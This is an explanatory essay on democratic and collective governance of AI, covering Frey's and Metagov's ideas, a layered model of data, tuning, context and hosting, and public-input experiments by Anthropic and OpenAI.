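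Schneider and colleagues also say that software can't replace a healthy culture. In another of their invented examples, the founder of an open-source project sets up an elected government and stands aside, but developers keep deferring to her.

Frey also argues in *Adaptive governance* (2024) that the best procedure for a group depends on whether its members trust each other's motives. Consensus suits a group whose members do, while formal voting works better once factions appear. He suggests that a group could detect factions by voting on everything twice, once in public and once in secret, and watching the gap between the results. The technology would help a group notice that trust is failing, but the members would still have to rebuild it.

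### Turning written rules into code

Even when members have agreed on a rule, a computer may misread it. Frey ran into this while using institutional grammar, the method of splitting rules into parts that he and his co-authors applied to 637 open-source projects. In *When policies are written by humans*, he gives two lists of qualifications for a job, based on real examples. Each follows the same opening words, which state that people with "the following qualifications" may apply:

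| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| five years of experience | Ph.D. |
| three letters of reference | J.D. (a law degree) |
| up-to-date certifications | M.A. |

Most readers understand that applicants need everything on the first list but only one of the degrees on the second. They rely on their knowledge of how hiring and universities work, since the wording doesn't specify this.

A program that applies the wrong interpretation would produce very different results. An applicant can have or lack each of three qualifications, which makes eight possible combinations. If applicants need all three, only one combination qualifies. If any one is enough, seven qualify. If "any one" is read as exactly one, only three qualify, and the program would reject an applicant for having both a master's degree and a doctorate.

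Numbers in rules can also be ambiguous. Six years of experience would presumably satisfy a requirement of five, but an employer who asked for three letters of reference might send back an application with four.

Frey thinks these problems are easier to solve when people write new rules than when software reads old ones. A drafting tool can make the author choose between "all of these" and "any of these", or write "at least five years". Existing rules rarely include that information, and he says this was once a "dealbreaker" for software that analyses language.

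He believes language models have changed this, because they have absorbed a lot of cultural knowledge along with grammar. He finds it "conceivable" that a program could work out from context how the items on a list fit together, though he says it will still take care. He doesn't report a test or an error rate. A researcher comparing thousands of documents can tolerate some mistakes, but a community that lets software enforce its rules would need someone to check the program's interpretation first.

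## What do Frey and Metagov propose for AI, and would it work?

Frey hasn't set out a plan for governing AI. His public statements on it consist of one talk, two podcast interviews and a co-written paper, and they deal more with how people should use AI than with who should control it. Metagov has been more specific. In November 2025 it published a guide to the points where ordinary people could influence AI systems, but the guide's credits don't name Frey.

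### Frey's own statements

Frey's clearest warning is that AI firms may keep getting more efficient as they grow, until one dominates the world economy. Frey (2025) raised this possibility in *Collective Intelligence vs Superintelligence?*, a March conference talk with a second speaker. As a made-up example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per user to run. A company with 10 million users has to recover $101 from each, while a company with 100 million has to recover only $11. The talk's abstract mentions possible responses but doesn't describe any.

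Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea that AI must end up this way. As they describe it, the usual case cites not only high training costs but also that a company with more users collects more data and so builds better models, and that the market is already concentrated. High training costs alone don't guarantee a monopoly, because several companies have already paid them, and the leader has to keep paying too, since a leading model is soon out of date.

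Frey's worry applies even without a single winner, though, because a handful of companies can shut the public out about as well as one can. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced systems.

In October 2025 Frey discussed AI on a podcast about governance. One chapter heading in Governance Futures' *Scaling Local* (2025) describes the role he sees for it as "developmental, not managerial", and the next describes AI as a tool for training people to govern. This fits his doubts about automating a group's chores. For example, an AI system could play an angry resident so that a new chairperson can practise handling one, while people run the real meeting.

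He took a similar view of education in an interview with Busson and Jolie (2026), in *Education for the stewardship of the commons*. According to the host's summary, which Frey reposted on his blog in *Me on Governance Futures and Education Futures (video)*, AI often replaces learning instead of supporting it, and running a meeting is a skill that people have to learn. None of this addresses what an AI company owes the public.

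The co-written paper deals more directly with AI oversight. Chakraborti, Frey and their colleagues examined 7,903 projects on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Projects that reported performance tests were more likely to document their risks. But among 789 entries to the site's best-known competitive ranking, the high scorers disclosed less. The study can't show that competition caused this, but it gives a reason to doubt that openness alone will produce disclosure.

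There is little else from Frey on AI. In October, Frey (2025) posted pages from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *Always Coming Home* as her "take on AI Alignment", which is a reading recommendation rather than a policy position. The schedule of Metagov's seminar, which he has helped to organise, includes many talks on AI up to January 2026. It lists him as a speaker only twice, both times in 2020, and neither entry mentions AI.

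### One assistant, four layers

Metagov's *Collective Governance for AI*, which Schneider edited, divides AI into layers, and a group can try to gain influence over one layer without controlling the rest. The four that matter most to a small group are data, tuning, context and hosting. The guide opens by objecting that people talk about AI "as if it is one thing", a single product from an enormous company. On that view, only the big companies could control AI, because only they can manage the complexity.

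Suppose a housing cooperative with 200 households wants an AI assistant that can answer questions about repairs, explain the house rules and suggest ways to settle disputes between neighbours.

It starts with **data**, the material a model learns from. The cooperative has years of minutes, repair records and complaints, and some of the complaints name people. Members have to decide what the assistant may learn from and who can withdraw permission later. The Serpentine Galleries in London faced this problem when the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 choirs from around the UK to train AI models that sing. The Choral Data Trust, which Serpentine presented at Metagov's seminar in 2025, was an experiment in how the singers could govern the recordings together. A choir is a good test case because no single singer can sensibly own the sound of the group.

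**Tuning** is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The cooperative could write principles for this training, such as "explain both sides of a dispute before suggesting a compromise". In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. It then picks the answer in each pair that fits the principles better, and those choices guide another round of training. The cooperative could copy Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public supplied the principles. But tuning takes technical skill, and 200 households may not have anyone who can do it.

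Most groups will find it easier to change the **context**, the text that a model receives along with each question. This usually includes standing instructions, called a system prompt, and relevant documents. At Metagov's seminar in 2024, researchers introduced Knowledge Organization Infrastructure (KOI), a project for managing a group's shared knowledge so that both people and software can use it. With a system like this, the cooperative could replace old bylaws with current ones in the assistant's context without retraining the model.

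A system prompt is attractive to vote on because members can read and edit it in plain English, but voting on it may give them less control than they expect. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines how researchers and policymakers think about system prompts, and finds that proposals often assume a prompt will reliably control a model's behaviour. The technical evidence doesn't consistently support this. Before relying on the assistant, the cooperative could ask it questions from 50 old disputes and have members check the answers. The cooperative would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

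Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* distinguishes mechanisms that produce predictable results from those that involve judgement. On Reddit, moderators use judgement when they write policy, and an automatic filter then applies the rules they program into it. A government needs both, and predictable procedures can keep a decision-maker with discretion in check. So the cooperative might let its assistant propose a compromise over noise, but require a vote counted by ordinary software before anyone pays a fine. Schneider builds on *Modular Politics*, which Frey co-wrote, but the extension to AI agents is Schneider's own.

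Governance gets harder if the assistant starts to act on its own, for instance by booking repairs or negotiating with other AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) derives seven design principles from research on human institutions, but treats them as hypotheses to test because they may not work for autonomous agents.

The last layer is **hosting**, which means running the model on a computer. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility gives people access to models from public institutions. One of these is Apertus, which Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in 2025. The cooperative could use a service like that, rent its own server or pay a commercial company to run the model.

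This choice determines how much control the AI company keeps. If the cooperative rents a closed model, the company can raise the price, alter the model or retire it, and members can't inspect what it learned in training. They can vote on data and context only within the limits the company sets. If the cooperative downloads an open model, nobody can take that copy away, but members still inherit the developer's training choices.

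They also depend on the developer for the next version. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, notes that there is little research on how such projects are governed. Open-source software projects commonly give more influence to people who contribute more and better work. That would favour engineers over the tenants who use the assistant.

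### Two trials of public input

The cooperative's members can at least vote on their own assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried asking the public about models that millions of people use.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution of 75 principles and trained a model on it.

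About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on it showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The exercise changed a product, but Anthropic chose which principle to take, and the researchers had decided whom to ask and which similar statements to merge.

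OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid outside teams to invent methods for gathering such input. It received nearly 1,000 applications in 2023 and gave ten teams $100,000 each. Several of the teams had links to Metagov. Tanusree Sharma presented one of the projects, Inclusive.AI, at Metagov's seminar, and Frey's co-author Amy Zhang worked on another.

A third team, which included Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what an AI system should consider when, for example, a user asks for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The team combined the judgements into a map of values that could guide a model's training.

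The political scientist Henry Farrell found the exercise too limited. His article *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, points out that OpenAI's call for proposals avoided questions central to the company's business, such as who decides on releases and who gets the money. The results wouldn't bind OpenAI unless it later decided they should. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI and Democratic Publics*, argues that schemes built on polite discussion overlook the organised factions that compete for power in a real democracy.

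After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to work on public input. In August 2025 it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes the answers suggested and declined others. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Neither company gave the public a binding vote.

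The Democracy Levels framework offers a way to compare these arrangements. Aviv Ovadya and his co-authors, several of whom have spoken at Metagov's seminar, rank them by how much power an authority hands to a democratic process. Near the bottom, the public only advises. Higher up, its decisions bind the authority, and at the top it also controls which questions come up and how the process itself works. The table applies that idea to the two trials, OpenAI's later survey and the imaginary cooperative:

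| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | What participants did | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner | Proposed and voted on principles | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI and the teams it funded | Tried out methods of giving input | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | Ranked sample answers | OpenAI |
| Cooperative with a rented model | Its members | Vote on data and instructions | The company, by changing or withdrawing the model |
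| Cooperative with a downloaded model | Its members | Vote on data, instructions and tuning | Nobody, for that copy |

All three company exercises belong near the bottom. They also fall short of what Frey and Schneider call effective voice, because nothing the participants said was binding. That is an inference from their work on online communities, and Frey hasn't assessed these exercises.

More recent work goes beyond polling. In *AGI Institutions Grid*, a talk to Metagov's seminar in May, Klingefjord (2026) presented a chart of the institutions that a world with powerful AI might need. Its rows range from dealings between two parties to the whole world, and its columns cover functions such as rights and incentives. The chart came partly from a workshop of 25 researchers in Paris. It's a way to find missing institutions, but somebody still has to build them and persuade companies to submit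 to them.

### Objections and replies

Ostrom's first principle calls for clear boundaries, and AI doesn't seem to have any. *Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should help govern AI because it will affect them all. But nobody can hold a meeting that includes everyone. Anthropic consulted only Americans about a model that people elsewhere would use too.

Dividing AI into layers solves part of this problem. It's easy to say who sang on a recording or lives in a cooperative, even if nobody can list everyone a leading model affects. For larger decisions, *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests bodies chosen by lot to represent various groups, including professionals and everyday citizens, but somebody still has to define those groups.

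Frey's views on membership suggest why a lottery might work better than open enrolment. On Enfascination, he describes a community that wanted tidy, thoughtful members and therefore watched whether visitors washed the dishes and brought dessert. Every visitor knew to do both, so the test didn't show who was tidy or thoughtful. By inference, a company or campaign group could easily fill a panel with its supporters if the panel were open to anyone who says AI affects them, while a random draw is much harder to rig.

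Most people also lack the expertise to tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a vote won't answer that question. But they don't need technical training to say how much privacy they would give up for a more useful assistant. Experts can estimate the consequences of each option and leave the choice to the public. The public can also help decide which harms experts should look for. In Metagov's *Social Impact Evaluations of Frontier AI Models with Faisal Lalani*, Lalani, of the Collective Intelligence Project, addressed the difficulty of getting public input to the places where decisions are made.

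Deliberation is also slow, and a panel that meets for six months may finish after the model it was discussing has been replaced. The public could instead set standing rules and let staff apply them from day to day. Frey's writing on adaptive governance suggests a refinement, in which a group uses a quick, informal process by default but any member can trigger a formal vote, as some legislatures do. A public panel on AI could then let routine updates through and stop only the ones that worried it. Applying the idea to AI is also an inference, and Frey warns that minorities can abuse such triggers to block everything, as with the filibuster in the US Senate.

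Some critics worry about what a majority would do with power over AI. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, shares the concern about AI concentrating power, but finds one popular form of the complaint that AI isn't democratic somewhat authoritarian. The worry about majorities is reasonable, because a majority that can set rules for everyone's chatbot could stop it from discussing a minority's religion or answering questions that most people find distasteful.

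Collective Constitutional AI had a partial safeguard. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and it can score a statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree. Suppose 800 people belong to one group and 200 to another. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.49.

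This protects minorities from some proposals, but it also leaves the hardest questions unresolved. In Anthropic's trial, participants split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the public constitution included neither position. In practice, the company will still have to decide how the model handles such conflicts.

Local control helps least against the dangers of the most capable models, because one group's rules don't protect anyone from another group's carelessness. Suppose 1,000 groups each run their own copy of a powerful open model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone use it for a serious attack. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

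Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that this makes central control look reasonable. He proposes a well-funded research commons instead of leaving the most advanced work to a few companies, but says he doesn't want openness regardless of the consequences. A commons could let more people study the dangers, but it would still need rules about which models to release.

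Under Ostrom's idea of nested layers, local groups could run their own assistants while a wider body sets limits on dangerous capabilities, though applying her idea to AI is again an inference. The public could have a place on that wider body, but its decisions would have to bind the companies, including decisions to delay a release. Neither trial gave the public any say over releases.
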